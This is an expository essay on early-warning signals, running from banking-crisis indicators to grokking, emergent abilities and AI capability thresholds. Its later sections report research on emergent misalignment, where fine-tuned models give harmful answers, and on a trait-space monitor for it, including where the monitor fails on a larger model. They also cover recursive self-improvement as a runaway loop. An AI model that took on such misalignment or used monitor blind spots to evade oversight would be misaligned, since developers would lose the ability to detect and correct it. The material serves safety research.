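The global financial crisis of 2008 provided another test of the indicators. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, compared 107 countries. They measured the damage by changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008, then looked for links with more than sixty possible causes measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, house prices, foreign reserves and government policy.

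Rose and Spiegel could not link most of the commonly cited causes of the crisis to the countries that suffered. This made them sceptical of early-warning systems, which must also predict when a crisis will come. Their follow-up, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), again found few clear and reliable indicators. Richer countries seemed to suffer worse crises, and countries with a current account surplus (roughly, those that earned more abroad than they spent there) seemed better protected from the slowdown.

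Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, found that countries with larger foreign reserves in 2007 suffered less, and that a recent rise in a country's real exchange rate predicted a fall in its currency. They defined the shock as running from late 2008 to early 2009, and think this is why their results were stronger than those of Rose and Spiegel, who used annual data.

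Frankel and Saravelos chose the period afterwards, which gave them some freedom to find a result. But they didn't have to search the 2008 data for a successful indicator, because their review of more than 80 earlier studies had already found that reserves and the real exchange rate were by far the two most useful. That makes the finding about reserves more convincing than a new indicator chosen from sixty would be. The finding can help a finance ministry judge how badly a global shock would hurt, but not when one will come.

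### Credit booms

The most widely used early-warning indicator for banking crises is the credit gap, developed at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. It is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. If a country's private debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. International banking rules suggest that regulators consider requiring banks to hold extra capital once the gap exceeds 2 points, with the requirement reaching its maximum at 10.

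The trend uses only data up to the date in question, so an analyst can calculate the gap at the time. But a long boom pulls the trend upwards, so the gap can stay negative for years after the boom ends. This makes a new boom harder to see.

Credit growth alone is a weak predictor of financial crises. Schularick and Taylor studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and showed that crises tend to follow rapid growth in lending. But *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) reports that in those data, a one-standard-deviation rise in annual credit growth adds only 2.8 percentage points to the probability of a crisis over the next five years.

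Greenwood and colleagues got much stronger results by looking for booms in both credit and asset prices. They used data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 and defined two "red zones":

- A country is in the business red zone if, over three years, business debt has grown by more than about 9% of GDP and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation.
- A country is in the household red zone if, over three years, household debt has grown by more than about 7.6% of GDP and house prices have risen by more than about 14% after inflation.

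The paper's summary puts the chance of a crisis within three years at 40% after such a boom, compared with about 7% in normal times. A crisis followed 34 of the 75 years in the business red zone (45%) and 42 of the 114 in the household red zone (37%). Together that makes 76 of 189, or 40%. But this total counts 19 years twice because both sectors were booming, and a crisis followed 15 of those years (79%). Counting each year once gives 61 of 170, or 36%.

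So 109 of the 170 red-zone years were false alarms by this standard, although some were just early. The United States, for example, was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, before the crisis that began in 2007. The first two years count as false alarms because the crisis was more than three years away.

To count missed crises, Greenwood and colleagues checked for each year whether the country had been in either red zone in the previous three years.

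| | Crisis began | No crisis began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zone in previous three years | 32 | 262 | 294 |
| No red zone in previous three years | 18 | 969 | 987 |
| Total | 50 | 1,231 | 1,281 |

A crisis began in 11% of the years that followed a red zone and in 2% of other years. Red zones preceded 32 of the 50 crises, a sensitivity of 64%. Lower thresholds for debt and prices would have raised that to 41, but a crisis would have followed only 20% of the alarms within three years. Seven of the nine crises still missed came soon after an earlier one, before credit and prices had time to boom again.

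Booms abroad can also help predict a crisis at home. Germany was far from either red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each one. Including these shares in the forecast raised Germany's estimated probability of a crisis within three years to 37%, and its crisis came in 2008.

These results benefit from some hindsight. Greenwood and colleagues set the thresholds using data from the whole period, which an analyst in 1980 would not have had. They got similar results when they set the thresholds using only earlier data, and when they ended the analysis before 2008. These checks are reassuring, but earlier research on many of the same crises had already suggested combining credit with asset prices, so only crises after 2016 can provide a fully independent test.

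With 36% of alarms right, a precaution that reliably works is worthwhile if a crisis would do more than about 2.8 times as much harm as the precaution. Greenwood and colleagues argue that governments should ignore such alarms only if they think false ones are extremely harmful. They suggest that the harm may be small, because economic growth after false alarms was close to normal. But the main harm comes from the lending and investment a country loses when its government acts on a false alarm. Growth after these false alarms doesn't measure that loss, because the countries mostly carried on as before.

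### Machine learning and the bank failures of 2023

Machine-learning methods can look for more complicated combinations of indicators, but fifty crises are little data to train them on. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz found in 2019 that these methods fitted past banking crises very well but forecast later ones worse than logistic regression, a standard method that gives each indicator a fixed weight. Bluwstein and colleagues, using data from 17 countries going back to 1870, found that machine learning forecast crises better than logistic regression. There is no strong reason yet to prefer machine learning, because the results depend so much on the data and the test.

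More data on credit would not necessarily have helped in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. It had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The credit gap for the United States was negative then. The gap isn't designed to identify individual weak banks, and it doesn't measure losses on bonds. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did measure those losses, and put American banks' unrealised losses on securities at about $620 billion at the end of 2022. A warning system for this kind of failure would have needed to combine such losses with a measure of how quickly depositors might leave.

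### Do markets slow down before they crash?

Scheffer and colleagues suggested in their 2009 review that market crashes might be critical transitions. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with daily share prices in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (2016). They looked at the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and at two other American and two European indices before the more recent crashes.

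Variance rose strongly before the Dow's crashes, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend, and the other indices gave broadly similar results. Stronger noise alone would produce this pattern, so Guttal and colleagues concluded that crashes are probably noise-induced and can happen far from any tipping point. They reproduced the pattern in a model with two stable states by gradually strengthening only the noise. Another stable source of variation could have hidden a rise in autocorrelation, so their result is evidence against critical slowing down but doesn't rule it out.

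Rising variance might still be useful as a leading indicator. Guttal and colleagues searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for periods in which variance rose almost without interruption (Kendall's tau above 0.9). They found 16, of which nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms.

The count of nine is generous. One signal started in 1926, three years before the 1929 crash, and another at the end of 1995, more than four years before the crash of 2000. With the 24-month limit used in the signals method, seven of the 16 signals were right. One of those seven came before a 1983 crisis in Israel, which an index of American shares would not be expected to predict. An investor who sold at the end of 1995 would also have missed most of the boom that followed.

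Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found slowing before the crash of October 1987. Their results for the Asian crisis, the crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008 were mixed or not significant. They used the Hong Kong index for the Asian crisis, and for 2008 they also tested measures of credit risk and expected market volatility.

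The two studies disagree about 1987 even though both analysed the S&P 500 index before that crash. Diks and colleagues note that the studies used different settings. A result that depends on the choice of settings is not a reliable basis for an alarm. Diks and colleagues studied only periods that ended in a crisis, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown.

The way traders respond to predictable price changes gives reason to doubt that share prices would reveal a coming crash. If investors knew that prices would fall next month, many would sell today, and the fall would come at once. A slow recovery from a small drop would give traders a predictable profit, and their buying would speed up the recovery. This argument is weaker for debt and house prices, which take much longer to adjust.

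The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleagues try to detect bubbles by fitting prices with the same kind of accelerating curve that seismologists used for accelerating moment release. They add oscillations that get faster as the critical time approaches. In July 2009 they predicted that a bubble in Chinese shares would most likely burst between 17 and 27 July, and the Shanghai index began a steep fall in early August. The forecast was close, but such a flexible curve can fit many price records, as it did with earthquakes. Sornette's group later began sealing its forecasts and publishing them afterwards, so that they couldn't be revised with hindsight. A few well-known forecasts still aren't enough to show how often the method gives false alarms.

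### Warnings that change the outcome

Unlike an earthquake warning, a warning about a financial crisis can prevent the event it predicts, and the alarm then looks false. Suppose a system gives 100 alarms, 40 of which would be followed by a crisis if nobody reacted. If governments act on the alarms and prevent half of these crises, the share of alarms that appear correct falls from 40% to 20%. The system's apparent sensitivity, the share of crises that it flagged, falls too. With another 20 crises that come without an alarm, it falls from 67% (40 of 60) to 50% (20 of 40).

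Berg and Pattillo note that a successful early-warning system might stop working once published. Officials also tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the last crisis. For example, if every country with low reserves built them up, low reserves would no longer help predict which countries would have the next crisis.

This difficulty also means that the designers of a bad system can always claim their warning prevented a crisis. Judging that claim requires checking whether the government acted after the alarm and whether it did enough to matter. Even then, economists can't observe what would have happened if the government had ignored the warning. Pace and colleagues had a comparison when they stopped fertilising a lake in response to an alarm, because a second lake kept receiving nutrients and bloomed.

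A published warning can also bring on the crisis it predicts. Berg and Pattillo point out that if investors all watch the same indicator, a bad value can cause a crisis that might not otherwise have happened. If depositors withdraw their money after reading that their bank may fail, the withdrawals may cause it to fail, and the warning then counts as correct.

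## Do neural networks show precursors before they acquire an ability?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step measures the network's error, called the loss, on a small random batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The weights are therefore the state of a dynamical system, and the noise comes from the random choice of examples.

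A neural network's loss sometimes hardly changes for thousands of training steps and then drops quickly, and the network gains a new ability. In the cases researchers understand best, this drop has a different cause from a critical transition, although the two look alike.

### Why a plateau is usually not a weakening state

A lake tips because rising nutrients change its stability landscape. In an ordinary training run, the data and the network's design stay the same, so the loss landscape does too. A plateau usually means the weights are near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The saddle was unstable from the beginning, but the weights leave it slowly because the loss is nearly flat there.

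The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂, and has to learn to multiply by 1. The loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)², with a saddle where both weights are zero. If both start at the same small value, their product u follows

du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

If a disturbance makes the two weights unequal, their difference shrinks at a rate of 1 − u, so it is a stable direction with 1 − u as its recovery rate. The table starts from u = 0.000001 and uses a lag of 1 for the autocorrelation.

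| Time | u | Loss, as a share of its starting value | Recovery rate of the difference | Autocorrelation of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | 0.00015 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | 0.77 | 5% | 0.23 | 0.79 |

Autocorrelation and variance stay flat for the whole plateau and rise only when the loss is already falling. The sum of the two weights, however, grows from the first step because nothing pulls it back. Someone who knew to measure the sum would have an early sign, but it would show the new solution growing rather than the old state weakening.

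*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for larger networks of this kind. Training stays near each saddle for a time that depends on the logarithm of the next component's starting size, then moves on quickly. In the example, making the starting value of u a thousand times smaller would lengthen the plateau by only about 3.5 time units. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cautions that nobody has proved this pattern for a whole training run in deeper networks. However, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found a similar landscape, in which a flat region leads to a sharp cliff and then another flat region, in a simplified model of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

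Critical slowing down can still occur. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) solves a simple classification problem with a memorising solution and a general one, where the stable solution switches from one to the other when a quantity called λ crosses 1/2. Close to that value, training can linger near the wrong solution for an arbitrarily long time. But λ is a property of the training problem and stays fixed during a run, so the slowing would show up when comparing runs with different values of λ, not as a trend within one run.

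### Grokking

The most studied delayed jump is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. A small transformer memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a transformer learning division modulo 97 that got at least 99% of its training examples right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on unseen examples stayed near 0% for tens of thousands more steps before it jumped.

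In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. Its task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. The network represented each number as an angle and added numbers by rotating around a circle, which handles the wrapping automatically.

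Once researchers understood the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at every earlier step, and they found that it had grown gradually. The network first memorised the examples, then built the general rotation mechanism alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy jumped during this last phase because the memorised answers had until then outweighed the rotation mechanism.

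These measures rise well before the jump, but Nanda and colleagues could define them only after reverse-engineering a network that had already grokked. Someone watching for an unfamiliar ability has no finished mechanism from which to define such measures.

### Alarms that don't need the finished mechanism

Researchers have since proposed many general precursors of grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of such measures, cites candidates based on topology, geometry, the synchronisation of circuits and the spectrum of the weights. With so many candidates and so few tasks, some will come before grokking by chance.

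*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes one of the better-tested candidate precursors, the commutator defect. Starting from the same weights, one run takes a training step on batch A and then one on batch B, while a second run takes them in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, scaled by the size of the steps. It is zero where the loss landscape has a constant slope and grows as the landscape becomes more curved.

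The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. In all 12 runs that grokked, this happened 600 to 1,600 steps before accuracy on new examples reached 90%. But the defect also rose 30- to 50-fold in runs on two harder formulas, and none of those runs grokked. In the runs that grokked, it rose at least 500-fold, so a higher alarm level would have separated the two groups. However, choosing that level would have required seeing both groups first, and the groups' curves overlapped early in training.

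In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) then applied the same alarm rule to two new tasks, so the signal was chosen before the test. The tasks were translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 command runs that grokked and missed the other. On the bracket task, the run-by-run results show that it preceded grokking in all 15 runs, though Xu's text also gives the count as 14.

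The alarm gives little indication of when grokking will occur. In two command runs that differed only in their random seed, it went off at step 1,500, but one run grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports that the lead time closely follows a power law in the time of grokking, but much of this fit comes from how lead time is defined. It is the time of grokking minus the time of onset, which is usually early, so the lead time and the time of grokking are often nearly the same. Only one run on each task failed to grok, so the false-alarm rate remains unknown.

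*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly the activity in a network's second-to-last layer spreads over the available directions. The measure ranges from 0 for a single direction to 1 for a perfectly even spread. In all ten runs, it fell below 0.609 before grokking, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. This threshold apparently came from the same runs, and another task needed a threshold of 0.655. In a simpler type of network, the measure also collapsed, but grokking never followed.

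*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) has a better design, because it includes runs that did not grok. Its measure, which describes how gradients spread through the network, separated these runs from the ones that did 100 to 200 passes through the training data before grokking. However, the measure crossed its critical value in opposite directions on the two tasks studied, so an analyst wouldn't know which direction to watch for on a new task.

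None of these signals measures a recovery rate. Two other papers report signs that physicists associate with critical points, but neither sign is a warning. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) found that a model's accuracy on individual problems jumped during training and that the variance of its solution lengths peaked at the jump. A mixture of old and new solutions could produce this peak. If old solutions take 100 steps and new ones take 200, the standard deviation is 0 when the model uses only one kind and 50 when it uses both equally. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found a peak in fluctuations early in training, when the connections between neurons reorganise, but the transition faded as models got larger.

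### Dividing training into stages

Language models go through abrupt changes too. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues linked one of them to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Researchers discovered this mechanism in trained models, and can now watch for it in a new model from the first training step. A precursor found in hindsight can therefore be used to anticipate the same ability in later models.

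A more general tool is the local learning coefficient, which *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses to study the stages of training. For small ε, the set of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the local minimum has a volume roughly proportional to ε raised to the power of this coefficient. If the loss is w², cutting ε to a hundredth makes the set ten times narrower, so the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which has a flatter bottom, the set becomes only about three times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/4.

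A low coefficient means many settings of the weights do almost equally well. Researchers plot the coefficient over a training run and place the boundaries between stages where the curve levels off. They can do this without knowing what the network has learned, which is an advantage over Nanda and colleagues' measures. But an analyst can't tell that the curve has levelled off without later measurements, so the method describes stages better than it predicts them. A flat valley also doesn't mean the network is about to change, since it can stay there indefinitely.

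Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often repeated themselves during a plateau, and that their internal representations of different words became nearly identical. The attention mechanism, which determines which earlier words the network uses, slowly improved while the loss barely changed. Repetition and near-identical representations also appeared early in the training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. These two signs could help someone recognise a plateau, but it is the progress in attention that precedes the jump in performance, and measuring that progress requires knowing which attention pattern the task needs.

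### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A separate dispute concerns models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores typically stay at the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues added that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

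Each point on a curve of ability against model size is a different network, usually trained from scratch. A jump between two sizes is a difference between separate networks, so there is no single state whose recovery could slow down beforehand. It is more useful to ask whether researchers can predict what large models will do from small ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the scoring often creates the jump. This can happen, for example, when a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and errors are independent.

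| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models get larger, their accuracy on each step of a task could rise steadily while their success on the whole task stayed near zero and then rose sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the result that improvement follows a predictable curve on smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct word.

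Sudden jumps on all-or-nothing scores still matter, because people often need the whole task done. A program with one fatal error doesn't run, so a model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 95% goes from nearly useless to fairly useful, even if that rate rose smoothly. Some jumps also appear on smooth measures, such as the sharp drop in loss on unseen examples during grokking. Du and colleagues argued in 2024 that abilities follow a model's training loss more closely than its size, and often appear once the loss falls below a threshold.

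Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is convincing for many curves that compare model sizes, but it doesn't show that learning within a single training run is always gradual.

### Predicting large models from small ones

If scoring hides gradual progress, a finer measurement should reveal it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes how Hu and colleagues (2024) let a model attempt each problem until it succeeds. A model with 50% accuracy per step solves a ten-step problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. A test that allows one attempt at each of 100 such problems would record no successes about 91% of the time, and the model would appear to have no ability. Hu and colleagues found that they could use small models to predict the chance of success on individual problems.

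Snell and colleagues (2024) gave smaller models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and extrapolated from there to the point where it would emerge without the extra training. Both methods can forecast an ability before anyone builds the large model, but only if someone has already thought of that ability and has a test for it.

*Position* (2025) describes a more complete prediction in a simpler setting. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on many skills, some of which came up much more often than others. They fitted a mathematical model to the first skill only, and the model then matched the times at which later skills appeared as they varied training time, data and network size. This is close to a true forecast, because the later skills weren't used in the fitting. The model is close to the equation for u above, with a slower growth rate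 for rarer skills, so a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes about ten times as long to learn. However, the researchers had built the task and knew how common each skill was, and nobody has a list of skills and their frequencies for the text that language models learn from.

Noise in the tests also limits these forecasts. *Signal and Noise* (2025) judges a benchmark by how widely it separates different models relative to how much its scores vary by chance. If small models trained on two different datasets score one point apart, but each model's score fluctuates by two points from one stage of training to the next, the comparison is a poor guide to which dataset will suit a large model.

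### Sudden changes in behaviour during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The new dataset changes the loss landscape all at once, like a sudden jump in a lake's nutrient levels, so the theory gives little reason to expect critical slowing down beforehand.

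Turner and colleagues (2025) identified, in hindsight, an abrupt internal change during such training, when the direction in which the weights were moving rotated sharply. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in a model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They saw a similar spike at about step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the rise in harmful answers and did not recur in later phases.

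Rao and colleagues also found what looked like hysteresis. Forty safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they repeated the risky training. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again when they repeated the risky training.

A simpler approach is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the intended task before misalignment appeared. A rule based on that average, such as stopping at 90%, would have been too late in two of the seven runs listed, where misalignment appeared at 75% and 87%. The researchers found the safe stopping points afterward by testing saved copies of each model for misalignment. Finding those points in time would require running the same tests during training.

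The strongest test of a monitor chosen in advance comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. It works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, compare the model's internal activity under instructions that encourage a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking, with its activity under instructions that discourage it. The difference gives a direction for each of seven traits.
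2. Every ten training steps, give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction.
3. Convert the seven numbers into a predicted share of misaligned answers, using a formula fitted to other datasets, and give an alarm if it exceeds 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on three datasets they had not used to build it. The best of three versions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. A monitor based on training loss alone missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous.

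But the monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour changed, 16 at the same checkpoint as the change, and four afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Like the watch app for convulsions, it mostly detects an event that has already begun. It is still useful because it takes little compute and can help developers decide when to run a full set of behavioural tests.

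The monitor also has to be fitted to each model. Nghiem and colleagues built it on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and it missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger model, Qwen 14B. After they refitted it with data from that model, it missed 16%. A developer would therefore need to deliberately misalign copies of each new model before relying on the monitor.

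## Do AI capability thresholds have the structure that the theory requires?

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that would each require specific safeguards. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs warning before a model reaches a threshold. Critical slowing down could give that warning only if reaching the threshold involves a loss of stability, as the collapse of a yeast culture does.

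The table compares three candidates with the conditions that the theory needs.

| | Threshold in a safety framework | Ability across successive models | AI that speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that restores itself | No | No | Yes, a steady rate of progress |
| Slow drift | No, ability rises in steps | No, ability rises in steps | Doubtful |
| Frequent small disturbances | None that test the threshold | None | Yes, such as failed experiments |
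| Continuous observation of one system | No, a few tests per model | No, each point is a new model | Possible inside a company |
| Loss of stability at the threshold | No | No | Not in the simplest model |

### Lines drawn by expected harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds called High and Critical in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It ties them to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working code to exploit them, all without human help. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches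 Critical needs safeguards during development.

OpenAI chose these levels based on the harm a model could do at each one, and a model can reach a level without any internal change. Similarly, a flood mark on a bridge shows the height at which water would reach the houses, but the river doesn't flow differently at that height.

Developers can also move a threshold while the models stay the same. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares a model's help to a novice with the tools available in 2021. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that developers will revise their thresholds as society adapts to AI. If most companies learned to repair software flaws within hours, a model that finds flaws would do less harm, and a developer could reasonably raise the threshold. A fold's position depends on the system itself, so nobody can move it in this way.

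The Critical threshold for self-improvement comes closest to being a dynamical threshold. OpenAI's leading indicator for it is a model that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is several months in which each generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. At four weeks per generation, about three generations would pass during three months of confirmation, so this indicator is far too slow to be a warning. A fivefold speed-up is also still a point on a continuous scale, and progress could settle at that pace or keep accelerating.

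### A trend with no resting state

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. Lee reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. These scores belong to three models from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not successive readings of one rising quantity.

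If a company releases a weak model, nothing pulls that model back towards the trend, and the company trains another one. An analyst could still remove the trend from the scores and calculate their autocorrelation, but the result would mostly reflect release schedules and errors in the tests. Sudden learning within one training run does happen in a single system, but grokking and similar jumps usually have a different cause from the transitions the theory describes.

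Nobody appears to have published a method that uses critical slowing down to warn of an AI capability threshold. The nearest proposal, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), describes how a small change in a control parameter near a fold could make extreme behaviour by an AI system much more likely. It suggests monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from the critical value, but leaves finding them in real AI systems to future work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) mentions early-warning signals in connection with a threshold beyond which people lose skills because they rely on AI, but that transition would be in society, with the AI's ability as the control parameter.

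Critical slowing down does suit some machines. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to monitor feedback systems such as aircraft and robots, which can become fragile as damage accumulates. A controller constantly corrects small deviations in these systems, so their recovery rate can be measured. "Loss of control" here means that the machine becomes unstable, not that people lose control of an AI.

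### A feedback loop that could run away

AI that helps with AI research is a more promising candidate. Better algorithms produce better AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. Two economists writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, study this loop to forecast whether progress will speed up.

Their paper with seven colleagues, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts from a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple form, it is

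dA/dt = R × A^φ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. R is research input, such as staff and computing power for experiments. The exponent φ measures how much past progress helps or hinders further progress, including by giving researchers better AI to work with. If φ is above 1, progress accelerates even when research input stays constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

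Suppose research input grows at a rate n. The growth rate of efficiency, g, then obeys

dg/dt = g(n − (1 − φ)g)

The paper uses an equivalent equation but doesn't address whether recovery slows as φ approaches 1. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows whether it does.

For φ below 1, growth settles at n/(1 − φ), where the bracket is zero. The slope of the right-hand side there is n − 2n = −n, so the recovery rate is n. The table uses n = 1 per year, so research input grows about 2.7-fold each year.

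| φ | Steady growth rate per year | Time for efficiency to double | Recovery rate per year | Autocorrelation at a three-month spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.3 months | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.2 months | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 months | 1 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 months | 1 | 0.78 |

As φ approaches 1, the steady growth rate rises steeply, but the speed of recovery doesn't change. If random disturbances are proportional to growth, the fluctuations get larger, but only in proportion to the average growth rate. Someone would therefore get a warning from watching the growth rate but not from watching for slower recovery.

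The reason is easier to see with h = 1/g, which is proportional to the doubling time:

dh/dt = (1 − φ) − nh

The stable value of h is (1 − φ)/n, which falls smoothly to zero as φ rises to 1. No unstable state approaches it, so this is not a fold. Testing recovery directly wouldn't help either. If companies suddenly stopped increasing their research input, growth would take a time of 1/n to fall to half its steady value, regardless of φ.

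Slower recovery could be a false alarm in this model. If a shortage of chips or electricity halved n from 1 to 0.5, autocorrelation would rise from 0.78 to 0.88. But the steady growth rate would halve, and φ would be no closer to 1.

The growth rate can also be a late warning. Suppose φ is 0.5, growth is steady at 2, and a new kind of AI suddenly raises φ to either 0.9 or 1.02. After six months, growth is 2.9 if φ is 0.9 and 3.4 if φ is 1.02, which would be hard to distinguish in noisy data. After three years, growth is 8.3 in the first case and 170 in the second. About three months later, the equation reaches infinity in the second case.

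No real loop would reach infinity, because something would run short first. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45%. Making the same process ten times cheaper again cuts the remaining total by only 8%.

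### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers, and the loop is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1:

1. The growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Both roughly triple each year, so this is about 1.
2. The gain in the Epoch index when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5 points.
3. The proportional gain in research effort from one more index point, which nobody has measured directly.

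The third number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so a gain of 15% per point would have made Anthropic's engineers roughly ten times as productive. They later reported that AI made them four times as productive, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

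This conclusion depends heavily on the first number. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all improvements in training are counted. That figure would raise the first number to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. The paper emphasizes how uncertain its inputs are, and its result is better read as "probably not yet" than as evidence that the threshold is far away.

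Newer evidence suggests that progress has already sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes an investigation at Anthropic in which METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

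A doubling does not show that the loop is self-sustaining. In the example above, growth after one year is 2.0 times its starting value if φ is 0.9 and 2.9 times if φ is 1.02. METR's interval includes both. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the report's analysis of various bottlenecks from the published version.

The investigation also suggests that warnings can come late. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. This is one researcher's reading, but if she is right, outsiders learned of the crossing only after it happened. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

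### How much warning OpenAI had

Developers currently rely on leading indicators, mainly scores on tests of dangerous abilities. We can use OpenAI's public statements to compare when it first gave a warning with when it rated a model at the threshold.

| Threshold | Public warning | Model rated at that level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025 | July 2025 | About one month |
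| High, cybersecurity | December 2025 | February 2026 | About two months |
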